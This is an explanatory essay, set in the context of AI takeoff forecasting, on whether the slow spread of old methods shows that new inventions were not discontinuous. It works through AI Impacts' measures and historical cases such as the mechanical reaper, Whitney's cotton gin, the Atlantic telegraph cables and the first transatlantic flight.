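# Whether slow diffusion of older technologies is evidence against sudden technological discontinuities

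## The question, and three reasons why an old method survives

Technological diffusion is the spread of a new tool or technique among the people and firms who could use it, and it often takes decades. American farmers kept cutting grain with scythes for about twenty years before buying mechanical reapers in large numbers. Some cotton planters kept their foot-powered gins, which separate the fibre from the seeds, for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney's faster machine of 1793. Economic historians study such delays to learn how farms and factories change, while some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat them as evidence about how big an advance the invention was.

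The argument is that people switch quickly to a method far better than their own, and since they switched slowly to this one, it was only a modest improvement, even if it looks like a leap in hindsight. Someone who finds the same pattern in case after case may conclude that leaps are rare in technology generally, and that AI is unlikely to produce one.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence for forecasts about AI, has applied a cautious form of this reasoning to Whitney's machine. Its *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (2020) treats the foot gin's long survival as weak evidence that the newer gin did not produce radically more value for its cost, at least for some growers. The general conclusion about technology is much stronger, and whether it follows depends on what "sudden" means and why the old method survived.

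### What "sudden" can mean

A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of technology far above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of such a jump in years. It estimates how long progress at the earlier rate would have taken to get from the last record to the new one, then subtracts the time that actually passed. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The 200 new units amount to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the record had been rising by 20 units a year, the jump would be only five years. AI Impacts counts jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred "large". It adds "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation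 of it.

The answer depends heavily on the measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight possible measures for cotton gins, including the cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, and the number of injured workers. A gin could improve suddenly on one of these measures without improving on another.

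A feature measure covers one property of a product, such as speed or size, and leaves out cost and other qualities. A value measure covers what a technology delivers for its full cost. Nuclear weapons show how much the two can differ. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had around 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts equates that jump to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But it found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of explosive power, though it calls its evidence weak. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years.

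Such cases are common. Grace found that the 16 trends tracking a single feature of a product averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts also has an intermediate category, performance proxies, for measures close to the purpose of an activity, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day. These still omit the price of the machine, so for this question they belong with the feature measures.

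"Sudden" may also describe a sharp economic break in output, wages or who holds the wealth. An invention can cause such a break only if it is valuable and enough people use it.

What we can learn from slow diffusion depends on which of these three meanings we use. We learn almost nothing about a feature, since armies keeping their stocks of TNT is no reason to doubt the energy of a nuclear bomb. We learn something about value, because people who hold out against a new technology presumably have their reasons. If the question is whether the economy changed abruptly, slow diffusion is one of the causes of gradual change rather than a clue about it.

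AI forecasters care about the difference because they disagree over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effect on the world rises steeply. These two changes need not happen together. According to AI Impacts, it matters whether a large discontinuity lies ahead because advanced AI that came in such a jump would be more likely to arrive sooner than predicted, take people by surprise and shift power between them. Research on how to prepare, or how to get a warning, would then matter more than research on when present trends will reach human level. The history of other technologies gives a baseline for judging whether to expect such a jump, and slow diffusion matters because it seems to offer an easy way to fill in that history where nobody recorded costs.

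### From invention to diffusion

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which presents AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet, distinguishes four steps that people conflate in everyday speech. Invention is the development of a new method. Innovation turns the method into products that people can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population. The essay argues that even if AI methods improve suddenly, the economic effects will not be sudden, because they have to wait for applications and diffusion. A forecaster can therefore expect slow economic change from AI without believing that the inventions are small. Much of the dispute over how fast firms adopt AI is about whether change will be sudden in this economic sense.

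The share of people who have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people adopt early, most follow within a fairly short period, and the rest adopt late. Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, notes that this pattern is common but not universal. The shape alone does not explain the delay. People may adopt because they met someone who had the new device, because enough of their group already use it, or because they have seen enough of other people's results to trust it. Young shows that each of these processes restricts how adoption can speed up or slow down, so researchers can test for them in good data, though few of the old records are good enough.

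Other models explain the timing of adoption by differences between users. In these threshold models, each user adopts once the gain from switching exceeds the cost, so different users adopt at different times. Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman (2022), in *Adoption of Innovations*, contrast this approach with imitation models, in which communication drives adoption. Slow diffusion may reflect how slowly news of a technology spreads if adoption depends on imitation, whereas under a threshold model it reflects how many people stood to gain at each date. The number who stood to gain is closer to what the forecaster wants to know, although still some way from it.

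### A small gain for all, a large gain for some, or a delay

Persistence is the continued use of an older method after a superior one is available. This definition doesn't specify for whom the new method is superior, or by how much. A user's advantage is what they gain by switching, after accounting for all costs and differences in quality. Persistence is compatible with at least three distributions of advantage across users.

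The new method may be slightly better for everybody. A farmer who would save five dollars a year has no reason to hurry, and will probably switch when the old tool wears out. This is the only case where the forecaster's inference is fully correct.

An old method may also survive because the new one is enormously better for some users and useless to others. A machine that needs a large field, a certain crop or steady water power can transform the farms that have these things, while the other farms are right to keep the old method. The old method's survival then shows how widely the advantage reached, but very little about how large it was for the farms that benefited.

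Nearly everyone may also stand to gain a great deal from the new method but be held back by what economists call friction: ignorance of the method, lack of credit to buy it, or conflicting incentives, as when the person who has to work with a new tool is not the person who profits from it. Adoption can also be delayed because a technology needs complementary investment in new layouts, skills and organisation before it is profitable. A firm that buys the machine and changes nothing else may gain nothing or even lose money, but the same machine may be very valuable to it after it has rebuilt and retrained. An observer who looks only at the early years could easily mistake a large eventual advantage for a small one.

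Each explanation would leave different evidence. If the advantage was small for everyone, people who switched should have done little better than people who did not. If it was large for only some, the holdouts should differ from the adopters, for example in the size of their farms or the quality of their product. If friction slowed adoption, we should find similar users side by side, some of whom had switched and prospered while others had not switched, and adoption should pick up when credit, information or incentives changed. The date when the last user gave up the old method does not show which explanation is right, so a historian also has to know who that user was.

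### The reaper

The standard example of a threshold is the mechanical reaper. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. Historians had usually attributed the surge to the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain and raised the price of wheat. In 1966 the economist Paul David argued that farmers had waited mainly because most American farms were too small for a reaper to pay before the mid-1850s (summarised in Rhodes, 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*).

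In an example with invented numbers, a reaper costs its owner $100 a year, including repairs and depreciation, and saves $2 of labour on every acre of grain. It breaks even at 50 acres ($100 divided by $2), so a farmer with less grain than that loses money by buying one. The district in this example has a hundred farms of three sizes.

| Grain on each farm | Number of farms | Labour saved per farm each year | Net gain from owning a reaper |
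|---|---|---|---|
| 30 acres | 70 | $60 | −$40 |
| 100 acres | 25 | $200 | $100 |
| 500 acres | 5 | $1,000 | $900 |

Seventy of the district's hundred farms keep the scythe, but the thirty that buy reapers hold 5,000 of its 7,100 acres of grain, so the machine cuts about 70 per cent of the harvest. Each of the five largest farms clears $900 a year from it. The share of farms that adopt the reaper is therefore a poor measure of its value, and the district's economy can change quickly even though most farms keep the old method.

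The small farms are weak evidence about the machine's performance. Suppose harvesting by hand costs $3 an acre in total. No reaper can save more than that, however fast it is, so one that costs $100 a year cannot pay for itself on fewer than about 33 acres. Farmers on the seventy small farms would keep their scythes even if the machine could clear a field in a second. A forecaster can infer from this that the reaper was not both very fast and very cheap, but cannot rule out an arbitrarily large jump in speed.

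David explained the delay by changes in the threshold. Railway building in the Midwest raised wages relative to the price of reapers, and farms grew as grain production moved west. In the invented district, a rise in wages that doubled the saving to $4 an acre would lower the threshold to 25 acres, and a reaper would then pay on all seventy small farms. With a more realistic spread of farm sizes, a steadily falling threshold reaches a few large farms first, then the many mid-sized ones, then the smallest, which produces the S-shaped curve without any imitation. A student paper, *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, cites David's estimates for the actual Midwest. At the start of the 1850s a reaper needed about 46 acres of wheat, 21 more than the average farm had. Over the next four years the gap shrank to five acres.

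Alan Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, pointed out a weakness in the model. Neighbours could share a machine, so the model should count all the grain a reaper cuts, not just the grain on its owner's farm. Two of the 30-acre farms above, with 60 acres between them, come out $20 ahead if they share a reaper. In a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers, Olmstead found that 24 per cent of the reapers in 1854 and 23 per cent in 1859 had joint buyers. Farmers also hired reapers out. A McCormick advertisement of 1849 claims that many buyers had earned back the price within a year by harvesting for their neighbours. The advertisement was meant to sell reapers, but diaries from the period mention such arrangements too.

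The argument went on for two decades. Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, conceded an arithmetic error that a critic had caught, but maintained that correcting just two of David's inputs would still nearly double the threshold. A higher threshold makes it harder to explain why farmers would buy reapers on their own. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers, helped by local markets and cooperative exchanges for the use of reapers. Sharing was limited because everyone's wheat ripened in the same few weeks, but farm size alone still cannot explain adoption as David argued.

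Olmstead's other complaint gives more support to the forecaster's inference. The early reapers were crude, heavy and unreliable, though David had assumed that the machine hardly changed between 1833 and the 1870s. Farmers complained that Hussey's clogged in damp grain and left too long a stubble. McCormick sold no reaper in the 1830s that its buyer kept, and later admitted that the two he sold in 1840 were not very useful. Much of the delay probably did reflect a small advantage, because a good reaper did not yet exist. A forecaster would have been right to conclude from the slow sales of the 1830s that the reaper of 1833 was no great leap, but wrong to conclude that the reaper of the 1860s was no great advance on the scythe. Slow diffusion measured from the date of the patent does not distinguish between the two machines.

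### How far survival should move a forecast

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. The calculation starts with a prior, the probability of the belief before seeing the evidence, and compares how often the evidence appears when the belief is true with how often it appears when the belief is false. Only the ratio of those two frequencies matters, so evidence that is common in both cases changes the belief little.

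Suppose, again with made-up figures, that out of 1,000 inventions, 100 were large jumps in value and 900 were smaller steps. Sixty years later, the old method was still in use somewhere in 60 per cent of the cases with a large jump and 90 per cent of the others. That makes 60 survivals after a large jump and 810 after a smaller step. Someone who learns only that the old method survived should put the probability of a large jump at 60 out of 870, or about 7 per cent, down from 10 per cent. Survival is therefore evidence against a large jump, but it lowers the probability by only about three percentage points.

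The 10 per cent prior is only illustrative, but it is not outlandish. Grace reports a large, robust discontinuity in 32 per cent of the trends that AI Impacts examined. She treats this figure as an upper bound for technology at large because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities. Most of the trends also measured features, which jump more readily than value does.

The main disagreement is over the 60 per cent, the share of large jumps that old methods survive. Someone who thinks that users are much alike, well informed and free to buy will expect a large jump to eliminate the old method. If old methods survived only 5 per cent of large jumps, observing survival would leave 5 large jumps against 810 other cases, and the probability of a large jump would drop to 0.6 per cent. Someone who expects wide differences between users, or a lot of friction, will put the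 figure near 90 per cent, which makes survival almost worthless as evidence. The history of diffusion is useful mainly for deciding between these two views.

In the same invented figures, the old method disappeared within sixty years after 40 of the large jumps and 90 of the smaller steps, so a disappearance raises the probability of a large jump from 10 per cent to about 31. On these numbers, a quick disappearance is much stronger evidence for a large jump than a long survival is against one. A forecaster who collects examples of old tools that survived, without also counting those that vanished, will underestimate the probability of a large jump.

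An old method's survival is strong evidence that the new one had only a small advantage if other explanations can be ruled out. The holdouts should resemble the adopters in size, product and wages. They should have known about the new method and been able to rent or share the equipment, or borrow to buy it. The evidence is stronger if they were still buying new equipment of the old type, because an owner who has already paid for a machine compares only its running costs with the full price of a replacement, and may sensibly keep it for years. The old method should be compared with the new one as it was at the time, not with later versions.

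How much of the old method survives also matters. We should expect a few old machines in remote districts after almost any invention, but an old method that still does half the work of an industry is stronger evidence against a large jump. If old methods kept that share after sixty years in 5 per cent of large jumps and 45 per cent of smaller steps, finding one that did would cut the probability of a large jump from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

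## The cotton gin and the foot gin, 1794 to the 1860s

AI Impacts' study of Whitney's gin is an unusually explicit attempt to judge how big an advance an invention was from how fast it spread. American planters grew two kinds of cotton, and a gin that suited one could ruin the other. Sea Island cotton, also called long-staple, has long fibres and a smooth seed that comes away easily, but it grew only along the southeastern coast. Short-staple or upland cotton grew across much of the South, but its shorter fibres cling to a fuzzy green seed.

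### Rollers and saws

The oldest gins pinched the fibre away from the seed. In the churka, which people in India had used for centuries, two thin rollers turn in opposite directions and pull the fibre through a gap too narrow for the seed. Hughs, Holt and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Cotton Gin*, put its output at about five pounds of fibre a day.

The foot gin was a churka with a treadle and flywheels, which left the worker's hands free to feed in the cotton. *What is Roller Cotton Ginning* (Bennett 2009), a republished booklet by a former government cotton engineer, puts its price at about ten dollars in the 1820s and its output at some 30 pounds a day. Labour was expensive, because ginners needed strength and skill and risked injury. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) is the main modern account, calls foot ginners "the most valuable men a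 planter owned or hired".

Barrel gins used animals or water to drive several pairs of rollers on one machine. Each pair still needed someone to feed it, so output per worker hardly rose. Joseph Eve solved that problem in 1788 with a self-feeding gin, in which toothed boards lifted the cotton to the rollers. Ordinary workers could tend it, but it was expensive and unreliable, and it shook so much that it needed a reinforced building. Lakwete writes that it left the quality of the fibre unchanged. But Thomas Spalding, a Georgia planter, recalled in an 1844 letter reprinted by Bennett that buyers complained of crimped fibre until planters gradually gave up the gin.

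Whitney replaced the rollers with wire teeth on a turning cylinder, which dragged the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. A brush swept the fibre off on the other side. The worker had to stop and dig out the cleaned seeds before adding more cotton. In 1796 Hodgen Holmes patented a version with circular saws, which lasted longer than wire, and an open bottom that let the seeds fall out so the machine could run continuously. Planters came to call such machines saw gins. They were fast, but they tore the fibre, and English mills preferred roller-ginned cotton.

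| Gin | Reported output per day | What it needed | Effect on the fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churka | 5 lb | One or two people to crank it | Kept its length |
| Foot gin | 25–30 lb | One strong, skilled worker; about $10 | Kept its length |
| Barrel gin with five pairs of rollers | 135 lb | A worker for each pair; animals or water | Kept its length |
| Eve's gin | 250–300 lb | Ordinary workers; animals, wind or water; a reinforced building | Kept its length, but some buyers complained of crimping |
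| Whitney's gin, cranked by hand | 50–80 lb | One worker | Torn |
| Later saw gins | 600–900 lb | Animals or water; usually a two-storey building | Torn |

These figures are for whole machines, so they exaggerate the advantage of the larger gins, which needed more hands and often animals as well.

### How large the jump was

AI Impacts estimates that Whitney's gin was a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. It collected claims about the output of gins and excluded those it did not find credible. In its data, output per worker grew by about 0.05 per cent a year until the foot gin appeared in 1747, and by about 4 per cent a year afterwards. Eve's gin set a record in 1788, and an improved version of Whitney's beat it in 1795. AI Impacts calculates that the 1795 record was 23 years ahead of the trend.

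Seven years had passed since Eve's gin, so the step amounted to about 30 years of progress, or roughly a threefold rise in output per worker at 4 per cent a year. All the credible figures are for improved copies of Whitney's machine, so AI Impacts had to estimate a range for the original. If the 1793 gin was already as good as the copies, that level of performance came two years earlier and the discontinuity was 25 years. If the 1793 gin accounted for only half of the progress since Eve's gin, the discontinuity was 13 years.

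The estimate depends heavily on the choice of trend. Under AI Impacts' rules, two jumps in a row establish a new, faster trend, and the foot gin and Eve's gin both count as jumps of more than a thousand years. If the researchers had kept the old rate of 0.05 per cent, the same threefold rise would have counted as more than two thousand years of progress. They are also unsure that the two earlier jumps happened, because records from before Whitney are so sparse that steady improvement could look like a jump.

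The data are poor in other ways. Most of the claims are second- or third-hand, and each is dated to when the claim was made, which may be long after the gin was built. Whitney's own figures differ widely. In a 1793 letter to Thomas Jefferson, quoted by Hughs and colleagues, he reported that one man turning the gin by hand cleaned 50 pounds a day and sometimes 60 to 80. But he also estimated that two workers could clean 2,500 pounds a day, as much as a hundred foot ginners. Larger gins driven by horses or water may explain part of the difference. AI Impacts rejected the higher figure because slightly later estimates are all below 400 pounds per worker.

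Scholars also disagree about what upland planters used before 1793. In the traditional account, which the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cotton Gins* repeats, roller gins were useless on short-staple cotton, so workers had to clean it by hand. Whitney said he had never met anyone who could clean more than a pound a day that way. If that account is right, even his hand-cranked gin multiplied an upland worker's output by fifty or more. Lakwete argues that most planters already used the foot gin on both short- and long-staple cotton, and Hughs and colleagues agree that Americans were cleaning upland cotton on rollers before anyone planted Sea Island cotton in Georgia. Whitney's hand-cranked gin, at 50 to 80 pounds a day, cleaned only two to three times as much as a foot gin cleaning 25 pounds.

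Both practices probably existed. History Moments' *Eli Whitney Patents Cotton Gin* (2020) reprints an account in which each head of a family had to clean four pounds of upland cotton a week by hand, on top of the usual fieldwork. Planters who extracted the work this way gave up no field labour, which might explain why not all of them bought a ten-dollar gin. The advantage of Whitney's machine therefore differed greatly among growers of the same crop.

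### From pounds per worker to value

AI Impacts is more interested in the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, but it has no direct data on this, so it considers how the output figures are misleading. They leave out the price of Eve's gin, the animals that drove it, the skill that foot ginners needed and the injuries that older gins caused. Correcting for these omissions makes Whitney's advance look larger, though correcting for torn fibre makes it look smaller. The researchers could not tell which correction mattered more, but leaned slightly towards a larger advance.

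AI Impacts treats the foot gin's sixty-year survival as evidence that Whitney's gin was not radically better for some growers. But mechanics rushed to copy it, and most plantations had one within five years, which suggests that it was much better for others. AI Impacts takes the two facts together as weak evidence that Whitney's gin was not radically better on average. It tentatively doubts that the gin was a large discontinuity in value, though it may have been a moderate one.

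Both facts are narrower than they sound. The claim about five years comes from a history of farming in Mississippi, where Daniel Clark, a wealthy planter, had a saw gin built in 1795 after seeing a traveller's drawings of Whitney's. By 1800 almost every plantation there had one. A book review in Global Maritime History also describes planters in the lower Mississippi valley adopting cotton and the gin quickly. Many of them were new to the crop, so they had no trained foot ginners or old machines to give up. Weak patent enforcement also helped the gin spread. Whitney and his partner Phineas Miller planned to install gins across the South and charge farmers for using them, but according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia, farmers in Georgia built their own versions, and the partners didn't win a lawsuit until 1802.

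The sixty-year claim comes from Lakwete. In the sentence AI Impacts cites, she compares the foot gin with the barrel gin, which the foot gin outlasted. She then explains that Eve's gin cost more and needed a special building. The foot gin's survival to the mid-1860s therefore partly reflects competition among roller gins. We can't learn anything from it about Whitney's gin unless we know what kind of cotton the last foot gins cleaned.

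### Sea Island planters

Saw gins were a poor choice for Sea Island cotton because mills paid for its long fibres, and the saws tore them. Suppose a foot ginner's labour cost a planter 50 cents a day, an invented figure. At 25 pounds a day, ginning would cost two cents a pound. Even a saw gin that cost nothing to run could save only those two cents, so the planter would lose money if torn fibre lowered the price by three cents a pound. No increase in speed would have made the saw gin worthwhile for a Sea Island planter, just as none would have made the reaper worthwhile for the small farmer in the threshold model.

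Sea Island cotton planters were still buying foot gins long after 1793. William Elliott of Beaufort, on the South Carolina coast, reported in 1827 that planters were importing them from the West Indies. Because they were buying new machines rather than wearing out old ones, this is strong evidence that the saw gin had no advantage on Sea Island cotton, though it is not evidence about its advantage on upland cotton.

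Later history supports this explanation. Hughs and colleagues report that saw ginning also did too much damage to Pima, the long-staple cotton that farmers in the American Southwest took up in the twentieth century, and that ginners there still use rollers. Long-staple growers have now declined to adopt the saw gin for more than two hundred years. Most American cotton has nonetheless gone through descendants of Whitney's machine, so it would be a mistake to treat the roller gins as survivals of an obsolete method and conclude that his machine was never much good.

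Sea Island planters did switch gins when a better one for their crop appeared. In 1840 Fones McCarthy patented a roller gin with a moving knife that pushed the seeds away from the fibre. One operator could clean 150 to 200 pounds a day with it, compared with about 25 on the roller gins then used for Sea Island cotton. It preserved the length of the fibre, and Hughs and colleagues say it became the gin of choice for the crop. If the last foot gins were cleaning Sea Island cotton, they survived for some 25 years alongside a machine that did at least six times as much work without the saw gin's drawback. A small advantage is unlikely to explain their survival. The remaining users may have grown too little cotton to justify buying the new gin, or lacked the money for it, but it is unclear from the sources which.

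Counting growers or gins also gives the coast too much weight. From about 1898 to 1917, the roller gins of the Southeast cleaned an average of just over 90,000 bales a year, less than 1 per cent of the 1910 American crop of 11.6 million bales. AI Impacts asks how much better the gin was "on average across cotton ginning needs", and an average weighted by pounds of cotton would depend almost entirely on upland growers.

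### The slower change on upland cotton

Upland growers did not all switch at once either. Lakwete's chapter titles, as listed by the bookseller Fishpond, date the "Transition from the Roller to the Saw Gin" to 1796–1830. She describes makers of the two machines competing for the short-staple market in the first two decades of the nineteenth century. According to Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, some farmers around Charleston used Eve's gin on short-staple cotton at about this time, and roller gins were still widely used well into the 1820s.

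Roller gins kept a large share of the market for a generation, which suggests that the early saw gin was not many times better value for all of these growers. This is better evidence for AI Impacts' conclusion than the foot gin's survival into the 1860s, because the saw gin could clean these growers' crop. Merchants and manufacturers complained that the fibre it produced was hard to spin. These complaints mattered less as gin makers improved the saws and manufacturers learned to work with shorter fibre. Output per worker jumped at first, but the value of Whitney's idea kept growing over several decades.

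Lakwete goes further and argues that "continuity ... marked the history of cotton and the gin in America." Planters had expanded their acreage and tried new varieties using roller gins, which supplied enough fibre of the quality manufacturers wanted. Eve had replaced the ginner's skill with machinery before Whitney came south. The story of a single turning point came from Miller and the judge in the patent suit, who accepted Miller's claim that the southern economy had been languishing until Whitney rescued it.

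Other historians have received Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* well. In *The Edelstein Prize*, the jury that honoured it in 2004 as an outstanding work in the history of technology endorses her finding that ginning was not the bottleneck that heroic accounts describe. The jury also accepts that Whitney's gin sped up both processing and the short-staple market. One reviewer found the traditional story in all five American history textbooks on the office shelf and judged that Lakwete had persuasively refuted it.

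In another passage, however, Lakwete calls the machine's arrival "as unexpected as it was unprecedented" and says that it filled a vacuum, because barrel gins had barely improved output per worker and Eve's gin was too finicky for most planters. The way gins worked could change suddenly while the industry changed gradually. AI Impacts notes that Lakwete may mean something different by continuity than it does, so her verdict is stronger evidence against a sharp economic break than against a jump in pounds per worker.

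### Hand ginning in India

An even older method, picking the fibre off the seed by hand, survived in some districts of India. In 1879 Forbes Watson published the results of trials of different gins, apparently to explain why Indian cotton production lagged behind American. He mentioned accounts of the hand method from about twenty years earlier, when Whitney's gin was already more than sixty years old. At first sight, its survival seems to count heavily against Whitney's gin.

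AI Impacts gives little weight to the survival of hand picking, because it had also survived alongside many other methods that were clearly more cost-effective. The churka, for example, was far quicker than hand picking and had been in India for centuries. Poverty, very small harvests or whatever else kept people from using the churka could also have kept them from using a saw gin. In that case, hand picking would have survived whether Whitney's gin was a small improvement or an enormous one.

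The same caution applies to later cases. Bennett cites a 1949 report that about 10 per cent of the Indian crop still went through churkas and foot-rollers. The foot-rollers were simple rods that women worked with their feet, unlike the American treadle machine. In 2007, Hughs and colleagues watched a woman in Mali clean cotton with a single roller. Modern gins were by then cleaning more than 20 bales an hour, and her use of the roller is not evidence that they were only slightly better. A family that needs a few pounds of cotton for its own spinning can sensibly use a tool that would be impractical for a commercial crop.

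Evidence from India is also hard to apply to the saw gin in particular. Bennett notes that most other countries came to favour McCarthy's roller gin, so an Indian grower who gave up hand picking might well have switched to a roller machine rather than a saw gin.

### Cotton output before and after 1793

AI Impacts found no surge in American cotton production after Whitney's gin appeared in 1793. Production was already growing rapidly in 1790, when the production figures begin, and it continued on a similar path. Export figures extend the series further back and join the later curve fairly smoothly, apart from an unusually low 1790. We might expect a surge if the gin had suddenly made cotton much cheaper, so AI Impacts treats the lack of one as some evidence against a large discontinuity in value.

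A single year's import figures are not much evidence, because the trade was still small. History Moments gives American cotton imports into Liverpool as 189,500 pounds in 1791 and 138,328 in 1792, a fall of 27 per cent just before the new gin appeared. With swings of that size, a change in the underlying growth rate would take years to show.

Output may also have depended on factors other than ginning. *Commonplace* attributes the expansion mainly to demand from Britain's mechanised textile mills. Whitney's gin did not speed up planting or picking, so planters still had to find land and force enslaved people to work it before they could sell more cotton. A large saving at one stage of production may not produce a visible jump in output if other stages limit it.

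An invention can also be necessary for later growth without causing a visible break in the curve when it appears. A foot ginner who cleaned 25 pounds a day for 100 days would produce five 500-pound bales. At that rate, the American crop of 1900, which Hughs and colleagues put at 9.3 million bales, would have needed almost 1.9 million foot ginners. Growers could hardly have reached that output with foot gins alone, even though the first few years after 1793 show no break. They might have reached it without Whitney, however, because McCarthy originally designed his gin for upland cotton, and other inventors would have had strong reasons to improve the roller.

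Even the date of the break is open to question. Hughs and colleagues describe a recent argument that Holmes had a saw gin by 1789. The evidence is partly local folklore, but it also includes newspaper advertisements and records of large shipments of green-seeded cotton before Whitney's patent. If this is correct, some of the growth before 1793 already came from saw gins, and comparing output before and after the patent does not separate the years with saw gins from the years without them.

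## Telegraph cables and aircraft against ships on the Atlantic

Historians still dispute how far Whitney's gin improved on earlier machines, but there is much less doubt that the first telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight broke the speed records for crossing the Atlantic by a wide margin. Grace lists the flight and both early cables, of 1858 and 1866, among the ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities. These cases test the forecaster's argument directly, because the jump is established and we can check whether the old method disappeared. It didn't disappear in either case, since ships went on carrying the mail after the cables opened and carried most of the passengers for almost forty years after the flight.

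### Two cables at a pound a word

Before August 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. The record steamship speed was 14 knots, which meant about nine days at sea. The first cable carried a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria to President James Buchanan in 16 hours, or about six words an hour. At that rate, a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, took four hours, roughly a fiftieth of the time by ship. For a message of that length, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates a discontinuity equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

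The cable saved less time on longer messages. Grace calculates that a ship was faster for anything above about 1,400 words, since the cable would have taken nine and a half days to send a message of that length. This threshold depends on which message we use to estimate the cable's speed. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours, and at that speed the ship would have been faster only above about 3,200 words. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer tried to fix this by raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after 400 messages.

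Eight years passed before another cable worked, even though people had much to gain from one. Cyrus Field, the American businessman who led all five attempts, could not raise the money until 1864 because the public had lost confidence in the scheme. In 1865 the new cable snapped after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it.

The cable of 1866 could send eight words a minute, about 80 times as many as its predecessor, according to the naval history blog Station HYPO. A ship would have been faster only for messages of more than 100,000 words, the length of a long book. Messages from London to New York still took 24 hours because of a gap in the line between Newfoundland and the mainland, but they were nine times faster than the steamer. AI Impacts measures a further discontinuity of 1,335 years.

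Few people could afford to use the Atlantic cable. Glover's *Cable Services* gives the opening tariff as £20 for up to 20 words and £1 for each word after that. In Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"*, from August 1866, the editors complain that the cable office charged them £24, or $120 in gold, for a twenty-word message because it also counted the date. According to the US Postmaster General's report for 1866, the Post Office issued 347.7 million stamps that year, worth $10.8 million, so the average stamp cost about three cents. Letters to Europe cost more, but even at ten times the average price, the editors could have posted nearly 400 letters for the cost of their telegram.

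A merchant who could make £100 by learning a price nine days early would have paid £20 for the news, while a family announcing a wedding would have sent a letter. The cable's owners had trouble finding enough customers like the merchant. PBS reports that they sent 2,772 commercial messages in three months of 1867, about 30 a day, which used only 5 per cent of the cable's capacity. They then halved the price to $46.80 for ten words, and daily revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800, so they must have sold more than twice as many words as before.

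Cables were limited by capacity as well as price. At eight words a minute, a cable working day and night could send 11,520 words a day, or about 38 letters of 300 words each, so ships would have kept carrying the mail even if telegrams had been free. The survival of the mail steamer is therefore evidence about the cable's capacity and price, but not about how quickly it delivered a short message.

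Short messages became faster almost overnight, but telegrams became affordable only gradually. Glover's figures show that the price fell to £3 7s 6d for ten words within three years, and to 1s 8d a word by 1884, a twelfth of the original rate. In 1886, according to History of the Atlantic Cable, three companies cut their price from 40 cents a word to 12 to try to ruin a competitor. At the exchange rate *Scientific American* had paid, that was about a fortieth of the price in 1866, twenty years earlier.

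Measures of capacity do not show the jump either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a system can carry by the distance it can carry it, and finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in that product between 1840 and 2015. The page has known errors that AI Impacts has not corrected, but the group thinks its conclusion is probably unaffected. If so, the cables were an ordinary step by this measure, even though they were a discontinuity of thousands of years by another measure of communication.

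### How gradual progress in aircraft produced a sudden record

By 1919 passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, as shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing. That June John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed was 106 knots, about four times that of the fastest liner. AI Impacts equates the jump to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

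Aircraft had not suddenly become four times faster. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, the same as the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace estimates that if the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even this comparison favors the Flyer, because it sets a brief top speed against an average over thousands of miles.

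Early aircraft such as the Wright Flyer flew only a few hundred feet, while a non-stop Atlantic crossing required about 1,600 miles. Both range and speed improved over the next sixteen years. Speed rose from 30 miles an hour to the 122 that Alcock and Brown averaged on their crossing, or roughly 9 per cent a year. This progress did not affect the transatlantic speed record until an aircraft could fly far enough to complete the crossing, and the record then reflected all sixteen years of improvement in speed at once.

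The size of the jump depended on when aircraft reached the necessary range. If one had crossed the Atlantic in 1911, after eight years of growth in airspeed at 9 per cent a year, it would have flown at about 60 miles an hour, and the record for crossing speed would have doubled instead of quadrupling. A longer wait would have produced a larger jump. The general airspeed record supports this explanation, since AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years in it between 1903 and 1976, and that came in 1956, long after Alcock and Brown's flight.

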